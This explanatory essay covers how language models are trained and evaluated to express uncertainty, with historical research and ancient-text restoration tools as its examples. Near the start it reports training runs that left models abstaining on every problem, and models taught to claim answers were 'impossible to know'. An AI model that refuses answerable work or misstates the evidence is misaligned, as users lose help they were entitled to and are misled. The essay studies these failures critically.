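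Researchers first trained a small network to navigate mazes, where it could either try to reach the goal or go to an easy-to-reach safe square. When the safe square was worth 0.4 points, two standard training algorithms soon produced a network that always went there. When it was worth 0.1 points, one of them produced a network that almost never did. A language model trained on mathematics also settled into a single behavior, abstaining on every training problem.

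These algorithms learn from the model's own attempts. Early in training, when most attempts fail, abstaining earns more reward than answering, so the model quickly becomes more likely to abstain. Once it abstains almost every time, the training sample contains hardly any attempts to solve the problem, leaving almost no training signal to move the model back towards solving it. Wei and colleagues avoided this result with a similar reward, perhaps because their models could already answer a fair share of the questions before training.

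The remedy, called GracefulRL, changes the quantity that training maximises. Let $p_S$ be the probability of success on a problem, $p_F$ the probability of a fallback and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The standard algorithms maximise $p_S + c\,p_F$. GracefulRL maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so a model that always abstains gets a very low value and training keeps pushing it to attempt the problem. The second logarithm also gives a very low value to a model that always makes errors, so training keeps pushing it to make fewer.

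GracefulRL's formula is more tolerant of errors than the simple reward. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed 10 per cent of the time, the model can't tell which ones will, and $c$ is 0.8. The simple reward is highest if the model always abstains, whereas GracefulRL's formula is highest if the model attempts the problem about 22 per cent of the time and is wrong in 20 per cent of all cases. A real model can do better if its reasoning reveals that an attempt is failing.

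Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five different instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", and matched each one to a value of $c$, so that each instruction stated a threshold in words instead of numbers. With the most cautious instruction, the model's error rate on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, fell from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It abstained on roughly three quarters of the problems. The model also solved more problems at a given error rate than a model trained with RLCR that abstained when its stated confidence was low.

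The model's written reasoning also changed. A model trained only on success wrote "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1", while the GracefulRL model wrote that it was "not confident in solving this problem" and abstained. The more cautious instructions also improved abstention on AbstentionBench, a set of mostly unanswerable questions, including some on history.

Caution can increase success. In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised wins from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and cut losses from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from. They haven't tested the method on long, multi-step tasks, and they acknowledge that the right fallback may be hard to specify and may differ between fields.

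### From "I don't know" to "no record survives"

When a model cannot answer a historical question, the right response depends on why the answer is missing. R-Tuning relabels the questions that a model got wrong. Kang and colleagues count wrong answers among twelve samples, and Wei and colleagues, in their version of R-Tuning, look for questions on which all 256 samples were wrong. The reward-based methods favor abstention or low confidence when an attempt would probably not match the answer key. In all these cases an answer exists and the model fails to produce it, so the training can teach a model about facts it does not know but not about matters that are unrecorded.

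R-Tuning-R confuses a model's ignorance with gaps in the evidence. In training, it used sixteen replacement phrases for questions the model had got wrong, whatever the evidence was. One of them, "I'm not sure", describes the model, but others, such as "It is impossible to know", "There is much debate" and "There is no public information available", are claims about the evidence. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Lyon". He died in Paris, so both replies are false, but a researcher who believes that the answer is impossible to know has no reason to keep looking.

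Existing sets of unanswerable questions don't fill this gap because the faults in those questions are visible in the wording, whereas the wording of a question about Hugh's birth doesn't show that the evidence is missing.

Datasets for checking claims come closer, because they supply the evidence. FEVER, which Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training, pairs claims with passages of text and labels them "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used two similar datasets from science and medicine. Their system breaks a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and a separate language model compares each condition with the evidence. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts an essential condition, accepts it if the evidence supports all of them, and otherwise returns "not enough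 information".

The system can also abstain when its confidence in a verdict is low, so it separates a lack of evidence from uncertainty about the verdict itself, as a historian would want. But Abdaljalil and colleagues built it to evaluate claims, not to train models. Its verdicts also cover only the sentences it receives, so a finding that those sentences don't settle a question doesn't show that no record survives.

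Training data for the stronger claim would have to describe the state of the evidence. An entry for "Why did Shakespeare leave Stratford?" would label the reason unrecorded, list the nearest documented events, such as the christening of the twins in 1585 and the pamphlet of 1592, and state who had searched which archives and when. The set would also need documented facts about people as obscure as those in the unrecorded cases, or a model could learn that an unfamiliar name means no record exists. It would also need questions whose answers are in archives but not in the model's training text, with "I don't know, but a record may exist" as the correct reply.

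Developers could then score the two kinds of ignorance differently. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a suitable reward might be:

| State of the evidence | Specific answer | "I don't know" | "No record survives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 1 if right, −3 if wrong | 0 | −3 |
| Unrecorded | −3 | 0 | 1 |

"I don't know" is the safe choice in both rows, and a false claim about the archives carries the same penalty as a false date. Inferred and disputed matters would need more detailed grading, because a good answer has to give the basis of the inference or the competing views.

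None of these training methods used data of this kind, and no public dataset of this kind appears to exist for history. Scholarly biographies and editions contain some of the raw material, mostly about famous people and texts. A historian would have to search the archives before labelling anything about someone like Dorothy Soer as unrecorded, and a later discovery could make the label wrong.

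## How uncertainty is worded and what readers make of it

Wording still matters once a model has learned when to abstain, because "I don't know", "nobody knows" and "the evidence suggests" make different claims even though they sound similar.

"I don't know" is true whenever the speaker lacks the answer, even if any record office could supply it. "Nobody knows" is a claim about the state of research, and a single document can refute it. "The evidence suggests" means that the speaker has inferred the answer, and a reader can test the inference only if the speaker names the evidence.

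The wording of uncertainty affects what a reader does next. A sensible reader who is told "I don't know when Shakespeare left Stratford" opens a biography, while one who is told "nobody knows" can stop looking for the date. A reader who is told "the evidence suggests that he had left by 1592" can ask to see the evidence. Some common phrases, such as "it's unclear", leave it ambiguous whether the speaker doesn't know or nobody does.

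### Rewriting an answer about Shakespeare

This invented answer about Shakespeare's lost years has the faults that earlier sections described:

> After his twins were born in 1585, Shakespeare taught at a country school near Stratford. In 1587 Sir Thomas Lucy's men caught him poaching deer, and he fled to London, where he took William Knell's place in the Queen's Men. By 1589 he was renting a room above a bookseller's shop and had begun to write. His success provoked Robert Greene, who called him an "upstart Crow" in 1592.

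The twins, Knell's death and the insult are documented. The school and the poaching are later anecdotes, and the place in the Queen's Men is a modern conjecture. The room above the shop is pure invented detail. Nothing in the wording separates these claims, because they are all in the same plain past tense. A better answer shows the status of each claim:

> The Stratford register records the christening of Shakespeare's twins on 2 February 1585. A 1589 lawsuit over family land names him but does not show where he was living. In September 1592 a pamphlet attacked an "upstart Crow" in the London theatre, and the pun "Shake-scene" and a parody of *Henry VI, Part 3* point to Shakespeare, so he had probably been writing plays for some time. No surviving record shows when or why he left Stratford, or how he earned his living in the years between. The stories that he taught school or fled after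 poaching deer come from accounts written more than sixty years after his death, and no known document from his lifetime confirms them.

The first two sentences state documented facts, and each names its source. "Therefore probably" marks an inference, and the sentence before it gives the grounds. "No surviving record shows" marks a gap in the evidence. The sentence about the pamphlet is partly documented and partly inferred, since Shakespeare's full name never appears in the pamphlet, but hardly anyone disputes that it refers to him.

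The new version is about twice as long as the old one. It contains only one "probably", because most of the uncertainty is in statements about the records.

### Precise claims and safe claims

A speaker can also handle uncertainty by making the claim itself less precise. Suppose someone asks when Shakespeare began writing plays. A model might answer "in 1592", because that year appears next to his name in so many accounts. But that year is only the latest possible date, so "by the early 1590s" is much safer. Whenever claim $A$ implies claim $B$,

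$$P(A) \le P(B),$$

so making a claim vaguer in this way can never make it less likely to be true. It can make it less useful. A reader who wants to know whether Shakespeare could have joined the Queen's Men in June 1587 learns nothing from "by the early 1590s".

The best degree of precision depends on what a true answer is worth and what a false one costs. In the following example, all the probabilities and values are made up. A correct answer earns more points the more precise it is, and the last column deducts 3 points for an error:

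| Answer | Chance of being right (%) | Points if right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1592" | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | −2.56 |
| "Between 1589 and 1591" | 67 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.59 |
| "By the early 1590s" | 99 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The three-year range scores best when there is no penalty, but a penalty leaves only the vaguest answer worth giving. A quiz player and the editor of a reference work could therefore sensibly give different answers from the same evidence.

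The alternative is to keep the precise claim and weaken it with a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "probably". If 1590 had a probability of 24 per cent, "perhaps in 1590" would be fair, but "probably in 1590" would break Bearman's rule that a biographer may write "probably" only when a claim is more likely than not. Historians often combine the two methods, as in "by September 1592, and perhaps several years earlier". This gives the limit set by the documents, followed by a guess that the reader can ignore.

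### Whether hedges match internal confidence

All of this assumes that a model's "perhaps" and "probably" reflect its confidence. The most recent large test of this is Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). Earlier studies interpreted models' hedges as people would, and found that the hedges matched the models' confidence poorly. Liu and Cohan set an easier standard, which is consistency. If a model always used "perhaps" where a person would use "almost certainly", a reader could learn how to interpret it.

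To measure a model's confidence in a sentence $s$, they drew $K$ further answers to the same question, $R_1$ to $R_K$, and had a language model judge which of them contradicted it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of } R_k \text{ that contradict } s}{K}$$

If three of ten new answers contradict "Shakespeare was probably in London by 1590", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. Its internal confidence for "probably" is the average over all the sentences in which it used the word. Liu and Cohan calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, after instructing the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

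Within one set of questions, each model's hedging words matched its confidence fairly consistently. A word's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences containing it with a typical error of between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For ten of the 13 models, hedges also clearly tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. A reader who has learned how much confidence a model's "perhaps" indicates on quiz questions therefore can't assume that it indicates the same on medieval charters.

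The averages for different words were also close together, with a standard deviation within each question set of only 8 to 29 per cent of the mean. Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to express different degrees of confidence. They reject the explanation that the models' confidence hardly varied, because it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But the range can be that wide even when nearly all the values are close to 1, so low variation may still explain part of the result for the most self-consistent models.

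Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one question set to the next when the researchers counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the agreement fell sharply for most models. The rank correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Whether these models hedged at all was thus a more dependable signal than which hedge they chose, but historians rely on the choice of word.

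Even wording that perfectly matched a model's confidence wouldn't help with legends that the model repeats every time. If the model stated Rowe's poaching story without a hedge, the wording would match its confidence but still mislead the reader.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The first draft of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* lists the relevant one as "Be honest and transparent". According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now be transparent about what they know and do not know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio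 manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style so that the form of an answer can suit each user's preferences.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a model that "acknowledges its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant" and conveys neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything" way.

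In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements and misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating it). Saying "I don't know" when nobody knows can create one. For example, "I'm not sure why Shakespeare left Stratford" is technically true, but it suggests that a better-informed source could explain it. By this standard, a model that has learned that the reason is unrecorded should say so.

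Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet the aims set out in these documents. Training can also work against those aims, since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

### What readers do with a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedges in AI answers. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let everyone search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw all the answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

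| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system (%) | 58.4 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Correct answer (%) | 74.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy almost to the level of people who did not use AI. Both differences from the group without hedges were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not significant.

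The study gives only weak evidence that the first-person form is better, though. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system. Impersonal hedges also clearly lowered agreement, from 84.7 per cent for unhedged answers to 70.9 per cent for hedged ones in the same group. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

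The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges still helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made any extra caution useful. When participants saw a first-person hedge, 34.1 per cent reported using their own internet search, compared with 23.0 per cent when they didn't. If the system were nearly always right, random hedges would lead people to doubt correct answers. The researchers had confirmed answers to all eight questions, so the impersonal hedge "It's not clear" was misleading if taken literally. The experiment therefore can't show how readers respond to an impersonal statement that is true, such as "no record survives".

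An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests that readers may not distinguish a speaker's ignorance from a lack of evidence. It measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. People relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, and the rate was the same for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", though the shared "maybe" could explain the match. They relied on "It's most likely" 84 per cent of the time, as often as on "I am sure it's". If readers of history behave the same way, they will often take a careful inference for a documented fact.

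### When an answer is always available

A confident answer can also affect whether readers admit their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. These details resemble many facts about obscure people in the past, because anyone with the source can check them but few people have written about them. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time. Its error rate therefore doesn't represent current assistants, and several stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly.

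Participants could always decline to answer. In some groups, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last two columns give the share of questions on which they withheld an answer:

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 314 | No | 36 | 6 |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 310 | No | 44 | 3 |
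| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17 | 1 |
| | | Yes | 21 | 2 |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 843 | No | 32 | 2 |
| | | Yes | 41 | 8 |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | No | 35 | 1 |
| | | Yes | 39 | 7 |

The effect appeared in every experiment, including the one where people had not asked for advice. Without money at stake, participants with AI answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for those without it. Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers. In experiment 2, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

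The payments set the same 50 per cent threshold for answering as the three-outcome reward that Wei and colleagues used to train models. On the figures from experiment 2, participants with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 8 cents. Money made participants with AI more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but still withheld far fewer answers than those without AI.

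Marcoccia and colleagues used only questions about films and acknowledge that the effect may differ when the advice is usually right. They also didn't vary how the advice was worded, so it is unclear whether a hedged answer would have led more people to write "I don't know". They counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. A historian might prefer that guess to a confident "green", since the next reader can see from the question mark that the answer is uncertain.

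### The case against constant hedging

Many people object that constant hedging makes answers useless and teaches readers to skip the hedges. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support to the first claim. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, and one complained that it was too "non-committal" to trust. This reluctance matters if they turn to a more confident system that is no more accurate.

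Simple arithmetic also supports the objection. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, which is just the model's overall accuracy. If it hedges only 25, including 15 of the 20 errors, a hedged answer is right 40 per cent of the time and an unhedged one 93 per cent, so the reader can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. A hedge used only as a set phrase is no more useful than the polite "this foolish minister does not know" that Chen and colleagues found in their Classical Chinese model.

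The claim that readers learn to ignore hedges is harder to assess. Participants in the medical experiment saw hedges on half of the answers and still reacted to them, but eight questions in about twenty minutes are too few to show what happens after months of use.

The objection applies to indiscriminate hedging, and Liu and Cohan's findings strengthen it. If whether a model hedges is the most consistent part of how it expresses uncertainty, a model that hedges everything loses that signal. The objection is much weaker against statements such as "a lawsuit of 1589 names him but does not show where he was living". That sentence contains no hedge, and a reader who skips it misses a fact about Shakespeare.

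## Restoring damaged texts with ranked alternatives

Some programs that restore ancient texts show probabilities directly, so a historian sees twenty possible readings of a gap or a chart of possible dates. A chatbot has to express its uncertainty in sentences, and it would usually give only one answer.

### Ithaca

Ithaca, the best-known early system of this kind, restores ancient Greek inscriptions and estimates when and where they were written. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues trained it on 78,608 inscriptions from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD (*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, 2022).

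The user enters the surviving text with a hyphen for each missing letter, as epigraphers (scholars of inscriptions) often do. Ithaca calculates probabilities for the missing letters. It fills in the most certain position first, keeps the best combinations as it works through the gap, and lists the top twenty. In one Athenian decree, six letters were missing before the ending -ία. Ithaca correctly ranked συμμαχία ("alliance") first, followed by ἐκκλησία ("assembly") and προξενία (a treaty between a state and a foreigner). All three words are typical of Athenian political decrees.

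For dates, Ithaca divides the period from 800 BC to AD 800 into 160 decades and gives each a probability. Its training labels are also spreads. If scholars date an inscription to 300–250 BC, the label gives 20 per cent to each of the five decades. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

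Here $q_i$ is the label's probability for decade $i$ and $p_i$ is Ithaca's. The penalty is zero if Ithaca also gives each of the five decades 20 per cent. If it puts 96 per cent on one of them and 1 per cent on each of the others, the penalty is 2.08, even though the favoured decade is within the scholars' range. Training therefore discourages dates more precise than the scholars' own. Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't give a model a range of answers to match, because each position has only one next token. The labels are still crude, since they weight all five decades equally even if the scholars thought one more likely.

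To test restoration, Assael and colleagues hid one to ten letters of undamaged text. Two graduate students of ancient history tried the task with and without Ithaca's list:

| | First choice right (%) | Right answer in top 20 (%) | Character error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3 | – | 59.6 |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8 | 78.3 | 26.3 |
| Historians with Ithaca's list | 71.7 | – | 18.3 |

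The students could search the training inscriptions for similar wording, but they averaged 50 restorations in two hours, so a specialist with more time would probably beat the 25 per cent. The last row is the best argument for showing a list, because the students could reject Ithaca's first suggestion when a lower one made better historical sense, and they did better than Ithaca's own ranking.

Ithaca also identified the right region, out of 84, for 70.8 per cent of inscriptions. Its date estimates fell an average of 29 years outside the scholars' range, though the median was only three years.

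Assael and colleagues then tested Ithaca on a real dispute. Some Athenian decrees use an old three-stroke form of the letter sigma, and historians long held that no public document with this letter was later than 446/5 BC. More recent work has moved many of the decrees to the 420s, which changes the history of the Athenian empire. The researchers trained Ithaca without the disputed decrees and had it date them. Its average date was 421 BC. Its dates differed from the newer proposals by about five years on average, while the traditional dates differed from them by 27. Ithaca uses only the wording, so its results give the later dates some support that doesn't depend on the shape of a letter. That support isn't fully independent, because scholars also assigned the dates of the inscriptions Ithaca was trained on.

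The training texts include earlier editors' restorations. Epigraphers warn against "history from square brackets", which means treating an editor's conjecture as if it were found on the stone. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca only makes suggestions, and that scholars' conjectures are the kind of result it should produce. That is a fair answer about how historians should use the list, but phrases that editors often restore will still appear more often in the training texts than the surviving letters justify.

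### Aeneas

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Assael works, followed Ithaca with Aeneas, a system for Latin. According to the laboratory's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Aeneas learned from more than 176,000 inscriptions and accepts a photograph as well as text. It uses the photograph only to work out where an inscription came from. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026) notes that just 5 per cent of the training inscriptions had images.

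Aeneas can also restore gaps of unknown length, which editors have long marked differently from gaps they can measure. For gaps of up to ten letters, its top twenty suggestions included the correct restoration 73 per cent of the time when it was given the length and 58 per cent when it wasn't.

Aeneas also adds a list of *parallels*, inscriptions with similar wording or origins. It turns each inscription into a list of numbers that reflects its text, date and place, and retrieves those whose numbers are closest to those of the damaged inscription. A historian can read the parallels and judge whether they support a restoration, but they are not necessarily the inscriptions that led Aeneas to suggest it.

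Google DeepMind tested the dating on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Historians dispute the text's date, and the chart had a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, matching the two main theories. Assael told Science News that this was "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty".

The two peaks are much more useful than an average. If a chart put 30 per cent of the probability around 5 BC and 70 per cent around AD 15, the mean would be about AD 9, which neither side supports. Ithaca's published dating accuracy is calculated from the mean, so it could hide a disagreement of this kind. But the chart doesn't give either side's reasons. Aeneas relied partly on the titles and monuments in the text, and an account of a long career includes details from many different years. The peaks may therefore come from the contents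 of the text and match the scholarly debate only because scholars use the same clues.

Twenty-three historians tested Aeneas on 60 inscriptions. They worked alone first, then with either its parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. According to Nature Asia, they found its suggestions useful in 90 per cent of cases, and their confidence rose by 44 per cent. Historians working with Aeneas also restored and placed inscriptions better than either the historians or Aeneas did alone. This improvement matters most, because a rise in confidence is by itself weak evidence that a tool helps. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people also became more confident when the AI advice was nearly always wrong.

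### Longer gaps and less familiar texts

Restoration gets much harder as gaps grow. McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo Restore*, present a language model with 24 billion parameters for historical Greek, trained on about 600 million words. It receives the text on both sides of a gap and generates ranked restorations, with or without an estimate of the length. The researchers point out that about 69 per cent of the gaps in their test data were only one to three letters long, and experts can usually fill those without help. They therefore also calculated accuracy with every length from one to twenty letters weighted equally:

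| Type of text | In top 20, gaps of 1–10 letters (%) | In top 20, lengths 1–20 weighted equally (%) | First choice right, same weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday papyri, such as letters and receipts | 80.6 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| Literary papyri | 54.6 | 32.7 | 17.5 |
| Stone inscriptions | 61.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

Receipts and legal documents repeat standard phrases, while literary authors write original sentences. That probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows.

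Ithaca's results suggest the same thing. On these stone inscriptions, its top twenty suggestions included the right answer for 43.0 per cent of the shorter gaps, compared with 78.3 per cent in its original test. Gap length can't explain the drop, because Assael and colleagues had already given lengths from one to ten equal weight. McGovern and colleagues had removed every test inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with Ithaca's training data, so some of its earlier success may have come from formulas that recur from stone to stone.

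General chat models did much worse than Apollo Restore on 200 gaps in everyday papyri, with the exact length of each gap supplied. Apollo Restore's first choice was right 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Both companies have since released newer models.

McGovern and colleagues also report that experts judged Apollo Restore at least as good as human editors in 77 per cent of cases. Its first choice matched the editor's reading in 63 per cent of the gaps that editors had restored in everyday papyri. Where the two differed, experts who didn't know which reading was which preferred the editor's in 55.2 per cent of cases and Apollo Restore's in 16.0 per cent, and rated them equal in 20.7 per cent. The 77 per cent figure combines the matches with the cases where experts preferred Apollo Restore's reading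 or rated the two equal. The experts were judging plausibility, because nobody knows what the lost letters were.

### Words that no list contains

A ranked list is most useful when the missing words also occur elsewhere. One of the papyrologists' test pieces was a tax receipt from AD 65, signed by Germanos, with the issuer's name missing. Apollo Restore ranked "Germanos" first because the name survives elsewhere on the receipt. Three of the four experts who worked without Apollo Restore had missed this.

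Without such a clue, a name is arbitrary, and the model can only suggest common or typical ones. A damaged funerary poem from Corfu breaks off after the letters Αἰ, where the grammar calls for the name of the dead person. Apollo Restore matched the poem's old-fashioned style by suggesting two forms of a word for the descendants of the legendary king Aeacus. Some of the experts admired this match, but McGovern and colleagues consider both suggestions unlikely. The dead person's name may have been nothing like them, and if it was rare, it would probably not have reached the model's top twenty suggestions.

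The list of twenty suggestions looks complete even when the right one is missing, which happened about two thirds of the time with literary papyri under the equal weighting. A simple remedy would be to add a final line for "none of these", which would show 60 per cent if the twenty readings had a combined probability of 40 per cent. When users gave no length, Apollo Restore occasionally did something similar by accident, returning nothing because every restoration fell below its probability threshold.

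Such a line would help only if the percentages were well calibrated, and top-twenty accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Assael and colleagues softened Ithaca's probabilities during training, partly to give historians a smoother spread of suggestions.

All these probabilities depend on the assumption that lost text resembles surviving text. Two experts noticed that Apollo Restore favoured readings more typical of papyri than of stone. In one inscription, it took a word for street paving to mean bedding. The tests depend on the same assumption, because researchers hide letters from surviving passages. Weather may damage a stone more or less at random, but a person who defaces an inscription chooses what to remove. If people usually cut out the names of disgraced officials, the surviving inscriptions will contain too few of those names, and a model will give them too little probability in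 the gaps where they once stood.

### Detecting ink in the Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum. Hundreds remain rolled up because opening them would destroy them. The Vesuvius Challenge, an open contest that began in 2023, awards prizes for reading them from X-ray scans. Software traces the layers of papyrus and flattens them digitally, and a neural network then marks where it detects ink. The ink is mostly carbon on carbonised papyrus, so it barely shows in the scans. A network that had learned Greek letters might draw them where no ink exists.

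The contestants avoided this by not having their models identify letters. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) explained that the ink detectors that won the 2023 Grand Prize had no language model or text recognition. They looked for ink in tiny patches of papyrus, and letters appeared only when software put the patches together.

Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, used the same principle to read the whole surviving part of a scroll for the first time. Their detector processed patches about 0.6 millimetres wide. The papyrus is about 8 centimetres high and has at most twelve lines per column, so its letters are probably a few millimetres tall and each patch would contain only part of a stroke.

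Letter shapes could still influence the detector through its training labels. Five times, the team had an expert refine the detector's predictions and used the results as labels for the next round of training. An expert who knows Greek may complete a faint letter without meaning to. The small patches limit this effect because the detector can learn only what a piece of ink looks like.

A new, higher-resolution scan of the scroll read in 2023 made some of its ink directly visible as bright deposits, which matched the text the earlier detector had revealed. This is stronger evidence than agreement between detectors, which could make the same error.

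When the first word emerged in 2023, papyrologists working independently marked thirteen letters and gave a confidence level for each, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023). They read πορφυρας, "purple", but one noted that it could be a noun or an adjective, or that its last letter could begin the next word. A second contestant found the same word with a different method, but he had seen the first result and chose the same area.

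The nine papyrologists who read the complete scroll accepted a reading only if the digital surface followed the papyrus closely, the letters looked the same in repeated images, and the readers endorsed it independently or reached a consensus. They put dots under doubtful letters and brackets around restorations, and they left 33 of about 860 square centimetres undeciphered. They used no AI to read or translate the Greek.

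McGovern and colleagues later tried Apollo Restore on a gap in this scroll. It ranked "we are by nature diverse" first and "to do as is in our nature", one of the editors' own suggestions, second. The editors had also mentioned that one letter shortly before the gap could be read differently. With that letter changed, Apollo Restore returned "to do as is in our nature", which McGovern and colleagues now think is right.

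One doubtful letter was enough to change the answer, yet Apollo Restore and Ithaca both treat such letters as certain. Before processing a text, the software removes the dots that editors put under doubtful letters. Apollo Restore discards more of the uncertainty when a text has several gaps. It fills them from left to right and inserts its first choice in each one before moving to the next, so a wrong choice in the first gap can affect all the others.

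### Transcribing words that nobody can read

Many historians now use chat models to transcribe handwriting and old print, and *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* reports that models which accept images now rival specialised text-recognition software on historical documents. These models combine two kinds of information that the ancient-text systems keep apart. For a word $w$ in an image,

$$P(w \mid \text{image}, \text{context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{image} \mid w)\, P(w \mid \text{context})$$

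The first factor is how well the marks fit the word, and the second is how likely the word is given the surrounding text. Ink detectors use only local marks, while restoration systems use only the surrounding text because the marks are gone.

Suppose a smudged word in a will could be "house" or "horse". The marks fit "horse" twice as well, but the context makes "house" nine times as likely. The odds are nine to two for "house", a probability of 82 per cent. A well-calibrated model would usually write "I leave my house to my sister", which would not show that the marks fit "horse" better. An editor could instead print "ho[?]se", or "[illegible]" if the damage were worse.

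The common way of scoring transcriptions makes the problem worse. It counts the letters that differ from a correct version, so a wrong guess like "house" may have only one error in five letters, while "[illegible]" counts as almost entirely wrong. Training or selecting models on this score therefore favors guessing. A low error rate also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are obvious nonsense, which a reader would notice, or sensible words that the writer never used.

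The comparison on Greek papyri suggests how risky such guesses can be. Even when the researchers marked the gap and gave its exact length, the best chat model's first choice was wrong about 85 per cent of the time. A smudged English word is much easier to guess, because the language is familiar and some ink remains. But if a transcription fills a gap without marking it, the reader has no reason to check the guess.

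### Evidence or hypothesis

If a historian accepts Ithaca's restoration of the word "alliance" and uses it to argue that Athens made a treaty, is the restoration evidence for the treaty, or only a hypothesis that itself needs evidence?

On a common definition, $E$ is evidence for a claim $H$ if it makes $H$ more probable. Say the historian had given "alliance" a probability of 30 per cent. Ithaca ranks the correct restoration first about 62 per cent of the time. Suppose it would rank "alliance" first only 5 per cent of the time when another word was correct. The new probability is

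$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.62 \times 0.30}{0.62 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.84$$

By this definition, the ranking is strong evidence. But the calculation holds only if the ranking adds something to what the historian already knew. If the original 30 per cent was based on the same decrees that Ithaca was trained on, the historian would be counting those decrees twice.

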